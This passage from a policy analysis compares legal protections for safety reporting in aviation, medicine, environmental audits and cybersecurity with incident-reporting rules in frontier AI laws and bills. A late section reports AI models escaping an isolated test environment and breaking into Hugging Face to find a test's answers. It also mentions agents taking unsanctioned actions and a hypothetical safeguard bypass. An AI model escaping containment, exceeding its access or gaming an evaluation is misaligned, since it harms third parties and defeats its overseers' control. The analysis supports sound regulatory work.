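Immunity cannot explain most of that increase, because the FAA's failed programme had offered it too. The difference was that reports went to NASA instead of the FAA. The FAA had recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from reporting, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA. NASA staff may call the person who filed a report for more detail, but they then remove everything that could identify that person and destroy the original.

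Three years later, the FAA tried to withdraw the immunity. Originally, one report protected everyone involved in an incident, including people who had not filed it. FAA administrator Langhorne Bond said that this had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. Bond also complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

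Bond's critics thought the damage was smaller. Congressman John Burton, who chaired the subcommittee that oversaw the FAA, calculated that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not check with NASA within the 45 days allowed. NASA's staff examined about 3,300 of the FAA's checks from 1978 and found a matching report in only 175. The two sides compromised that year by keeping the waiver but limiting it to the person who filed, who could use it only once.

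The current version is slightly more generous. The FAA will not fine a person or suspend their licence for a violation if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found that the person committed another violation in the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

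The FAA may still record that the person broke a rule. A separate regulation bars it from using the report itself to discipline anyone, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. These protections do not stop an injured passenger from suing.

The number of reports grew from just over 5,000 a year in the late 1970s to about 32,000 by the 1990s, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, although Eisenbraun had worried that the narrower waiver would discourage people who had already used it. NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023 and now usually receives more than 10,000 a month, according to its newsletter, *CALLBACK*. A government can evidently narrow a waiver without destroying the reporting system, at least if people trust whoever receives the reports.

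However, the growth in reports doesn't reflect candour alone. Since 1979 each crew member has had to file a separate report to get the waiver, so one incident can produce several reports. Online forms have made filing easier. The count also depends on how many aircraft are flying. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

### Whether the reports prevented crashes

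Some ASRS reports exposed hazards that might have killed people. In one case, a controller gave a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a dark night a heading and permission to descend to 3,500 feet. Worried about the terrain, the pilot asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. The pilot's report was the second of its kind, and after NASA passed the information on, the FAA changed its procedures there. By the end of 2023, NASA had sent 7,436 safety alerts of various kinds.

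People disagreed about how much of this was new. Bond said the FAA's regional directors all agreed that ASRS had given them no significant useful information they did not already have. The system's own advisory subcommittee praised it highly in 1979 but accepted that it had not yet caused significant changes in the organisations that run American aviation. Bond and the subcommittee were on opposing sides of the argument over immunity, and neither side measured crashes.

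Near-miss counts are also a bad substitute for crash counts. Moore writes that near-miss reports rose every year after 1982, yet the 24 midair collisions in 1985 were the second-lowest total in 20 years. The FAA found no statistical correlation between the two counts.

The same ambiguity arose when the FAA let air traffic controllers report mistakes without fear of punishment. Reported incidents rose from 1,895 in the year ending in September 2011 to 4,394 the next year, according to AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses*. The FAA attributed the rise to better reporting and noted that high-risk incidents had become a smaller share of the total. But it had also introduced automated detection at some facilities, and government auditors were not convinced that better reporting explained the whole increase.

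### Denmark's patient-safety law

Medicine borrowed heavily from aviation. *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps* reviewed 12 near-miss reporting systems outside medicine and found that all were confidential or anonymous, but only some offered legal immunity.

Denmark's Act on Patient Safety, which took effect in January 2004, required hospital staff to report adverse events, meaning harm or near-harm caused by treatment rather than by the patient's illness. In return, it barred employers, health authorities and courts from penalizing anyone for filing a report. Patients could still seek compensation, and the authorities could still act on information from other sources.

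The system received several thousand reports in its first year and well over 100,000 a year a decade later. Much of that growth came from Denmark extending reporting to general practice and local care services in 2010 and to patients and their relatives in 2011. The duty to report and the protection for reporters also began on the same day, so nobody can tell from the totals how much each contributed.

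Even without the law, Danish doctors had less to fear from lawsuits than American companies do. Denmark compensates many injured patients through an administrative scheme that does not require them to prove negligence. A report about a mistake is therefore less valuable as evidence, and a doctor who files one is less likely to end up in court. The law's apparent success is better evidence for protecting employees from their superiors than for protecting companies from lawsuits.

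### Admitting mistakes to American patients

In 2001, without waiting for new legal protection, the University of Michigan's health system began investigating patients' complaints openly, telling patients when its care had injured them, and offering compensation if the care had been unreasonable. When it thought the care had been reasonable, it explained why and defended itself in court if necessary.

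*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) used records from 1995 to 2007 to compare the hospital's claims before and after the change.

| Measure | Before | After full implementation |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient visits, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient visits, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 |
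| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

The hospital's liability costs also fell by more than half. But malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan towards the end of the period, and comparing one hospital with its own past cannot separate the programme's effect from that trend. The hospital also had the unusual advantage of insuring itself and employing its doctors, so it could settle claims without persuading an outside insurer. The figures measure lawsuits rather than injuries, so they don't show that patients became safer. They do suggest that a large institution can admit mistakes without a surge in claims, even when it remains fully liable.

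Most states have tried apology laws, which are closer to a use bar. The Patient Safety Act protects reviews that doctors send to outside organisations, whereas apology laws protect what a doctor says to the patient. They make the apology inadmissible in a malpractice trial, in the hope that doctors will apologise more and patients will sue less. Some cover only expressions of sympathy, while others also cover admissions of fault.

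McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) tested that hope in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*. They obtained eight years of claims from a national insurer that covered 90% of American doctors in one specialty, and compared doctors in states with and without apology laws. For doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, the laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment to resolve a claim. For surgeons, the laws made no substantial difference to either.

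This design is stronger than the Michigan comparison because it covers many states that changed their laws at different times, although it concerns a single specialty. The data do not record who apologised, so the laws might have failed because few doctors changed what they said. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi favour a different explanation, that patients learn something new from an apology. A surgical patient can often see that an operation went wrong, but a patient whose doctor missed a diagnosis may not know until the doctor admits it. The patient can't quote the apology in court but can hire a lawyer and look for other proof.

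A rule against using public safety filings as evidence in court could disappoint developers in the same way, since people could still read the filings and sue. Michigan's hospital offered injured patients money as well as an explanation, which may be why claims against it fell.

### State laws on environmental audits

The brewer Coors faced fines in Colorado over emissions it had discovered and disclosed, which helped to start a wave of legislation. From 1993 onwards more than 20 states passed laws to encourage companies to audit their own compliance with environmental rules. Some states made the audits privileged, some offered immunity (usually from government penalties for violations that the company discovered, disclosed and corrected), and many did both.

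The federal Environmental Protection Agency opposed the privilege laws and in 1995 adopted its own Audit Policy, which gave companies no privilege. Instead, if a company found a violation, reported it promptly and fixed it, the agency would waive or reduce the part of the fine that reflected the violation's seriousness. The agency could still take away any money the company had saved by breaking the rules.

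An early survey suggested that the state laws had achieved little. The National Conference of State Legislatures (1998) found no significant difference between manufacturing plants in states with and without such laws in whether they carried out audits or disclosed violations. However, the laws were new and the answers were self-reported. Companies in every state could also use the federal policy, which would have narrowed any gap between states.

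*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel 2008) used records of actual disclosures and found that plants were more likely to report their own violations to the federal agency if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. They were also more likely to do so if regulators had recently inspected them or taken some other enforcement action, so the threat of being caught encouraged disclosure too.

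Companies may disclose violations for tactical reasons. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford 2007) examined hazardous-waste plants and found that those that reported their own violations were less likely to face an inspection afterwards. Frequently inspected plants were also the most likely to disclose. Stafford suggests that a company might report a violation to keep inspectors away. Many of the violations reported under the federal policy concerned paperwork, which a company can admit to with little harm to itself.

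In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that plants that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. But these plants had volunteered, so they may already have been planning to improve. Guerrero and Innes's finding on pollution is more useful to legislators because comparing state laws avoids part of this problem.

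Immunity seems to have led to more disclosures than privilege did, which makes sense because privilege helps a company keep its audit secret and gives it no reason to tell the regulator what it found. Privilege may still have encouraged companies to look for problems and fix them quietly, which would fit the lower pollution that Guerrero and Innes found under it. Sweeping immunity may have had the opposite effect because companies had less to lose from violations they could have prevented.

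Most of this immunity was from government fines. It didn't free a factory from paying neighbours made ill by its emissions, so these studies cannot show what would happen if a legislature took away injured people's claims.

### Sharing warnings about cyberattacks

Companies that detect a cyberattack can warn others by sharing technical details, such as the internet address it came from or a sample of the malicious software. Many hesitated because they feared lawsuits over customers' privacy or accusations of colluding with competitors. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, a company is not liable for sharing these details with the government or other companies if it follows the Act's rules, which include removing irrelevant personal information. The Act also exempts such sharing from antitrust law and preserves any privilege that covers the material.

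The Act is voluntary, unlike the compulsory reporting law of 2022, but like that law it leaves customers free to sue over weak security.

Information sharing fell sharply even though the Act's legal protection remained in force. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of warnings shared through the department's automated system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. One large contributor had stopped sharing because of security concerns, and participation had also dropped. This count excludes whatever companies share privately, but a fall that large shows that removing liability is not enough if participants distrust the system or get little from it.

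The Act lapsed on 30 September 2025, when Congress failed to renew it. Industry groups had warned that lawyers would then tell companies to stop sharing information. In November, Congress restored the protection until 30 January 2026, and early in 2026 it extended the protection to 30 September. A company that shares information after that date needs to check whether Congress has renewed the protection again.

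The 2025 lapse was a poor natural experiment. It lasted about six weeks and coincided with a government shutdown that sent home many of the officials who would have received the warnings. Companies could also reasonably expect Congress to restore the protection retroactively, as it did. Even a precise count of warnings from those weeks would reflect both the loss of protection and the loss of staff.

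### Reporters, duties and results

The programmes differ so much that a success in one is weak evidence for another.

| Programme | Who reports | Voluntary or compulsory | What the protection removes | Change in reports | Evidence of safer conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss immunity, 1968–71 | Pilots and controllers | Voluntary | FAA penalties for everyone involved | Probably more, but without reliable counts | None measured |
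| ASRS | Mostly individual aviation workers | Voluntary | FAA fines and suspensions, within limits | Large increase with several causes | Specific hazards corrected |
| Denmark's Act | Health workers, later also patients | Compulsory for health workers | Discipline and punishment for reporting | Large increase, partly from wider scope | Not established |
| Apology laws | Doctors | Voluntary | Use of the apology at trial | Not measured, though some doctors faced more lawsuits | Not measured |
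| State audit laws | Companies | Mostly voluntary | Government penalties, access to the audit, or both | More disclosure with immunity, though a survey found no effect | Less pollution under limited protection |
| Cyber sharing law of 2015 | Companies | Voluntary | Liability for the sharing itself | Large fall in one federal system despite protection | Not measured |

The aviation evidence is mainly about individuals. A pilot who makes an honest mistake worries about losing a licence, and the FAA can remove most of that worry with a waiver. The pilot also has a personal interest in safer flying. A company that reports a dangerous product has to consider damages, lost sales and a possible recall, and can have its lawyers edit the report before anyone outside sees it. The state audit laws are the closest match to a frontier AI developer's situation, and they mostly offered relief from fines.

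Protection also serves a different purpose when reporting is voluntary. ASRS has to offer pilots an incentive because a pilot who stays silent breaks no rule. A company with a legal duty to report must file something, so protection can only make the filing more candid. None of these programmes measured candour directly. The closest evidence is that about 70% of early ASRS reports described human error, including mistakes that reporters had not told anyone else about. But those reports went to an agency that would destroy the reporters' names, which a company making a public filing cannot expect.

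Reporting systems meant for learning tend to need opposite rules from those meant for accountability. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine industries and found that few systems serve both purposes, so a government that wants both may need to build more than one. American aviation has separate systems. A pilot's confidential report to NASA does not replace the compulsory notice of an accident, and the waiver of penalties does not apply to accidents.

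The lack of accident data is partly unavoidable, because serious accidents are rare and many things besides legal protection for reports affect them. A regulator could learn more by comparing reports with an independent record of incidents. If radar detects 100 near misses both before and after a new protection takes effect, and controllers report 40 of them before and 70 after, the regulator can tell that reporting has improved and near misses have not become more common. With only the controllers' reports, it would see a 75% increase but could not tell whether controllers were reporting a larger share of near misses or more near misses were happening.

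## What frontier AI laws and bills require and protect

Lawmakers writing rules for frontier AI have mostly chosen to keep safety filings confidential, rather than barring their use in court, as railroad law does, or waiving penalties, as aviation law does. California and Illinois exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but neither state stops an injured person from using a developer's filing in court. The FRONTIER Act, the main House bill, wouldn't prevent that either.

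### What developers have to file

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and other American laws have followed it closely. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework and follow it. According to the text in the AGORA database, these larger developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

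New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California. Its rule on reporting incidents is stricter. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* explains that a developer must report within 72 hours once it reasonably believes an incident has occurred. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident, so a developer there could argue that it had discovered nothing until its investigation was over.

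Illinois also set a 72-hour deadline and a reasonable-belief standard. Its SB 315, now *Public Act 104-0538*, adds a yearly audit from 2028. An independent auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any important departures and assess the company's internal controls. The developer must then publish the report, with redactions.

The FRONTIER Act, which is before the U.S. Congress, would require similar audits of developers that have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. Developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion would also have to hire a licensed evaluator. The evaluator would judge whether a developer's framework and safeguards were good enough, while an auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework. The evaluator would have to report at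 least every six months.

Anthropic has drafted a rival bill, the AEGIS Act. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* summarises a Politico report on the draft. Under the bill, developers would publish frameworks and transparency reports and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Evaluators registered with the department would periodically assess developers and their models.

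The European Union's AI Act covers more models, because its safety requirements begin at 10²⁵ operations unless the EU's AI Office grants a waiver. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that developers can comply by following a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Developers that have not signed, such as Meta, must show that they comply by other adequate means.

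| Law or proposal | What developers file | Deadline for incident reports | Who receives incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Nearly the same as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
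| Illinois SB 315 | The same as in California, plus a yearly audit report | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent danger to life | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The same as in California, plus yearly audits and, for the largest developers, outside assessments | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent danger to life | Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who opt in |
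| AEGIS Act (draft) | Framework, transparency reports and incident reports | Not reported | Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act and code | Framework, a report on each model, and incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office |

In California and Illinois, an incident report can be very short. The developer has to give the date, say why the event counts as a critical safety incident, say whether it involved internal use and describe it in "a short and plain statement". Under the EU code, a developer has to analyse the root cause, set out the chain of events and list the corrective measures it has taken or recommends. It must also send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and file a final report within 60 days after that.

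The European report would therefore be much more useful to an injured person's lawyer, including in America. A plaintiff in California could request the developer's copy in discovery. An American use bar that covered only filings with American agencies would leave this more detailed report available to plaintiffs.

### Who can read the filings

Frameworks and transparency reports are public in all three states, though developers may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. California and Illinois require the developer to describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and to keep the redacted text for five years. Illinois also requires developers to keep the full audit report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards. These rules help plaintiffs because a court can order a developer to produce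 the unredacted documents.

The public cannot get incident reports from California, but the state's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The two offices must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. Illinois has similar rules and also exempts from public disclosure unredacted audit reports and any of the auditor's working papers that the state receives.

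Neither state's sharing clause mentions the summaries of risks from internal use, an omission that Arnold and Llerena (2026) criticise in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so these summaries may contain the earliest warnings of a danger to national security. Yet a state emergency office may be unable to share the summaries with the federal officials who could act on them.

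The public will get only anonymised totals, which California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly from January 2027. Someone harmed in an incident may never learn from these totals that the developer reported it. But there are so few frontier developers that readers may be able to guess which one was behind an unusual case.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department show incident reports only to staff with a specific need to see them, but any state attorney general could opt in to receive the reports too. A state could then act when the federal government did not, but many offices would hold copies of a confidential document. The bill does not exempt those copies from state public-records laws. Its exemption from federal freedom-of-information requests covers the licensed evaluators' reports and supporting materials but does not mention incident reports. To withhold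 incident reports, the Commerce Department would have to rely on a general exemption, such as the one for confidential business information.

### False statements and penalties

| Law or proposal | False-statement rule and exception | Maximum penalty | Who can enforce it | Rule on using a filing in a private lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith | $1 million per violation | Attorney general; employees can sue over retaliation | None |
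| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney general | None reported |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney general | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Bans knowingly inaccurate or misleading statements in transparency reports, with California's exception | $1 million per violation per day | U.S. attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in | None |
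| AEGIS Act (draft) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | None reported |
| EU AI Act and code | Penalises incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the European Commission, if intentional or negligent | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | None, though the code says that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing |

California's ban on false statements is broader than the FRONTIER Act's. If a developer's chief executive falsely told a journalist that its model could not help anyone build a biological weapon, California could seek a penalty. The federal ban would not apply, because it covers only transparency reports. The federal ban would also require proof that the developer knew the statement was inaccurate. The good-faith exception adds little to that requirement, since a developer can rarely say in good faith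 what it knows is wrong.

The bill is stricter about what the largest developers tell the Commerce Department after an outside assessment. They could owe a penalty for any material misrepresentation or omission. The bill does not require proof that they knew about it, and it makes no exception for good faith. A developer that deliberately lied to the department could also be prosecuted under section 1001.

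The maximum penalties differ widely. Suppose a developer files its first incident report 30 days late. In California, it would probably owe at most $1 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, each day would count as a separate violation, so it could owe $30 million. In Europe, a company with €10 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €300 million. Anthropic's June policy framework also proposed linking penalties to global annual revenue and raising them for repeat offenders, according to Quartz (2026).

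California and Illinois require every frontier developer to report incidents, but the penalty for failing to do so applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act would penalise developers of any size.

### Whether an injured person can use a filing

The California and Illinois laws contain no rule about evidence, so a plaintiff can obtain a developer's incident report in discovery and show it to a jury. Each law also expressly preserves rights and remedies under existing law, so a developer would struggle to argue that the public-records exemption implies wider protection. Kodama and Chen describe New York's law as quite similar to California's, except that it requires faster incident reports and more detailed frameworks. New York does not appear to have added a rule about evidence.

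Injured people cannot sue over a breach of these laws. The Illinois law states that it creates no private right of action, and in California only the attorney general can seek the penalties. But a plaintiff who sues for negligence can still cite a developer's failure to follow its safety framework as a violation of the law.

The EU code's statement that a report is not an admission resembles the American disclaimer for safety reports sent to the FDA. That disclaimer does not keep the reports out of evidence. National courts in Europe would apply their own rules of evidence and the new product liability rules on disclosure.

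An independent auditor's report isn't the developer's own statement, so a court might exclude it as hearsay if a plaintiff offered it to prove that the safeguards were weak. The plaintiff could still use it to show that the auditor had warned the developer. A jury could normally see the developer's reply to the auditor, because the reply is the developer's own statement.

The FRONTIER Act would create a series of documents that could become evidence in a lawsuit. After receiving an assessment, a very large developer would have 14 days to tell the evaluator in writing how it had made the recommended fixes or planned to. The evaluator would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether this was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the developer would have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the findings, including the opinion. If the developer rejected a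 fix and the danger it addressed later killed people, their families could use these documents to seek punitive damages. A developer that made every recommended fix would have equally good evidence that it had taken care, if the court admitted the evaluator's opinion.

The bill's safety standard could add to the developer's exposure to liability. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. To show that it met this standard, a developer might have to compare in writing possible deaths with commercial or scientific benefits. The bill would therefore push developers to write analyses similar to the cost-benefit analyses that led Viscusi's mock jurors to award larger damages, and it would not protect developers who wrote them.

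A licensed evaluator would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless the plaintiff proved by clear and convincing evidence that the evaluator's wilful misconduct had led to death or serious injury. The developer would not get this immunity. Protecting evaluators might persuade more firms to become one, since a single catastrophe could otherwise bankrupt them. But it would also reduce their financial reason to be careful, so the public would have to rely mainly on the Commerce Department to revoke the licences of bad evaluators.

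### How federal law would affect state lawsuits

The FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose new obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. It would therefore override most of what SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 require. States could still enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers, including ordinary negligence and product liability law, so most injury claims would probably survive. The bill is therefore less of a threat to plaintiffs than the medical device statute in *Riegel*, which has no comparable exception for general laws.

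A claim that a developer deceived the government would be harder to bring. If incident reports went to the Commerce Department instead of a state office, a developer could cite *Buckman* to argue that only the federal government may punish lying in them. A person misled by a false transparency report would have a better case, because developers make those reports public.

The FRONTIER Act came from a June discussion draft that also contained liability protections for sharing cybersecurity information. The sponsors split the draft into several bills, and the FRONTIER Act does not contain those protections. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the draft would have overridden state laws on how developers build AI models, but only for three years unless Congress renewed the provision. The FRONTIER Act's override has no end date.

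AEGIS would also replace state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The published accounts do not say whether AEGIS would preserve injury claims, probably the most important question for anyone who wants to use a filing in court.

The bills also differ on how easily the government could stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order could last 90 days and be renewed. Under AEGIS, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A developer might report dangers more readily if a judge had to approve the suspension, but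 that requirement could also delay stopping a dangerous model.

### An incident that the laws may not cover

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. During an internal test of their hacking abilities, they had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

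OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report this. Arnold and Llerena point out that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, and that three of the four kinds require actual harm, such as bodily injury. New York's law was not yet in force, but it would probably have made no difference. The fourth kind requires no injury, but it has several conditions:

- The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
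- This must happen outside a test designed to produce such behaviour.
- It must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The second condition is arguably met, because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities, not their willingness to deceive. The first is less clear, because the models may simply have used every means they could find to complete the task. Arnold and Llerena think the last is the hardest to meet, since the break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage. They add that a developer often can't tell whether a model was being deceptive until someone investigates, although a report is mainly meant to start that investigation.

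OpenAI's disclosure is weak evidence that developers will admit serious failures even when no rule protects them. Hugging Face had already gone public and might have traced the attack to OpenAI, so staying silent could have been riskier. Anthropic later disclosed that its models had also caused security breaches, and Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called for congressional hearings, according to CFO Dive. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is almost entirely voluntary, companies that come forward will face more scrutiny than those that do not.

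A broader duty to report would reduce that disadvantage. The FRONTIER Act would require a report whenever a developer lost control of a model or someone gained unauthorised access to its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face incident might well count as a loss of control, but the bill does not define the term, so a developer could dispute that. Arnold and Llerena instead propose requiring reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields or expose safety and security failures.

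Arnold and Llerena also recognise that a duty to report risk assessments could discourage testing if the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments. SB 53 has this weakness, because it requires summaries of "any assessment" of internal use without specifying what a developer must test. They recommend minimum requirements. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that the law does not punish companies for looking for problems. That would make the reports less useful to plaintiffs, much as removing pilots' names does with NASA's reports, but it would also make it harder for a regulator to follow up with the right developer.

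By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The required review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so it would not address the gap that the Hugging Face case exposed.

### An accusation that OpenAI broke its framework

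The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking its published framework, and therefore SB 53, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the framework then required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

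OpenAI said it had complied with the law. It accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had intended those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It did not believe this model could do so. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The Midas Project could make this accusation because OpenAI had published both its framework and its assessment of the model. But it could not sue OpenAI under SB 53, so the attorney general would have to decide whether to ask a court to interpret the framework. OpenAI's defence also shows why developers might prefer vague wording, and SB 53 sets no minimum for how specific a framework's commitments must be. The FRONTIER Act would deal with this by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks. Under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, developers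 could later weaken a commitment, but they would have to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

### Congress after the midterm elections

The FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to Saxena, its lead sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped in September for a November hearing and thought Congress could combine the bill with related ones for a December vote. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

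Senate negotiators have been working on a bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The duty of care could matter more to plaintiffs than any of the filing rules. If injured people could sue under it, they could use a developer's filings to show that it had breached the duty. If only the government could enforce the duty, and the override also displaced state injury law, injured people could have fewer rights than they do now.

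Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate technology companies, but their plans for AI are not yet clear. Most Democrats have resisted federal bills that would weaken state safeguards, so a broad override of those safeguards may be harder to pass in the new Congress. The party also gained six governorships and full control of six more state governments, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may act before Congress.

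## Which protections would suit frontier AI

Congress or any state that acts next will have to borrow rules from industries that differ from frontier AI in important ways. Those differences weigh against immunity and against any rule that keeps a developer's raw test results out of court. The case is stronger for a narrower rule that protects a developer's frank written analysis of dangers that have not yet hurt anyone.

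### How far the lessons of other industries carry over

Khan counts roughly five frontier labs in a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint for federal law. NASA's reporting system for pilots depends on removing names, which would be hard to copy with so few companies. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends that standard incident reports use categories broad enough that each contains a sufficient number of reports. With five developers, a category that broad might reveal little more than that a model had misbehaved.

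A government can watch five companies closely. Khan suggests that at this scale, government staff might assess models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. A regulator that can inspect every developer has less need to offer legal protection in return for candour.

American regulators can't do that yet. Arnold and Llerena argue that authorities will need investigative powers, because they often won't know which details to ask for until after a serious event. The FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. Congress, would let the Commerce Department order a new assessment of one of the largest developers to reproduce or check earlier findings. Until regulators have such powers, both sides of the argument over protection have a point. Franker reports would be especially valuable, because a weak regulator learns little beyond what developers choose to tell it. But lawsuits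 are then the main pressure on a developer to fix a danger, because the regulator can do little about what it learns.

A use bar is fair only if injured people can prove the facts another way, which is hard when a developer holds the only record of its tests. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, developers advertise the safety of their models based on internal tests that neither the government nor independent researchers can validate. Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, describes developers as having "functionally exclusive access" to evaluation results.

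Businesses that use a model may have some evidence of their own. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires businesses that deploy high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control. But those logs record what the system did for a customer, not what the developer knew before release.

Developers were already publishing frameworks and system cards voluntarily, so a use bar covering them would gain little. But developers might publish less now that plaintiffs quote these documents, which would also limit what researchers can study. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) examines 18 incidents in which AI agents broke rules, and notes that its record depends on what somebody disclosed. Outside testing can fill part of the gap. The UK AI Security Institute tested agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models, and reported that the agents took unsanctioned actions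 in 10 of 122 runs.

Developers also write most of their own safety standards, and a use bar would give them less reason to keep those standards loose. But immunity for developers that follow their own frameworks would reward loose commitments far more directly, because each developer's framework would then determine when anyone could sue it.

Liability is least effective at deterring the largest harms, because a developer can't pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and its developer could pay at most $40 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $400 million. It would therefore refuse to spend $500 million on a precaution that removed the danger. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would solve this problem.

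A jury's anger at a written finding would not increase what the developer pays for a disaster this large. The finding might still determine whether the developer is liable at all, but governments cannot rely on a use bar or the threat of damages to make developers test for such dangers, so they would have to require the tests.

### One failed safeguard under four rules

Suppose a developer adds a safeguard to stop its new model from helping criminals attack hospital computers. In a test before release, its staff try to get past the safeguard 200 times and succeed four times. The developer reports this to a regulator and adjusts the safeguard. When the staff repeat the test they succeed once, and the developer releases the model. A criminal then gets past the safeguard and shuts down a hospital's systems, and several patients die.

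The test results are open to dispute. A failure rate of 2% may sound low to an engineer, but a million attempts at that rate would produce about 20,000 failures. The repeat test is also weak evidence that the adjustment worked, because a drop this large would occur by chance nearly one time in five even if the adjustment had done nothing. A developer reporting frankly would explain this to the regulator, whereas one writing with a jury in mind might state only that it had strengthened the safeguard.

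The table's last column reuses the invented figures from earlier: a $1 million test, a 10% chance of a flaw, a $20 million fix that may fail, and a written finding that quadruples the jury's award.

| Rule | What the regulator learns | What the families can prove | What the developer gains by not testing |
|---|---|---|---|
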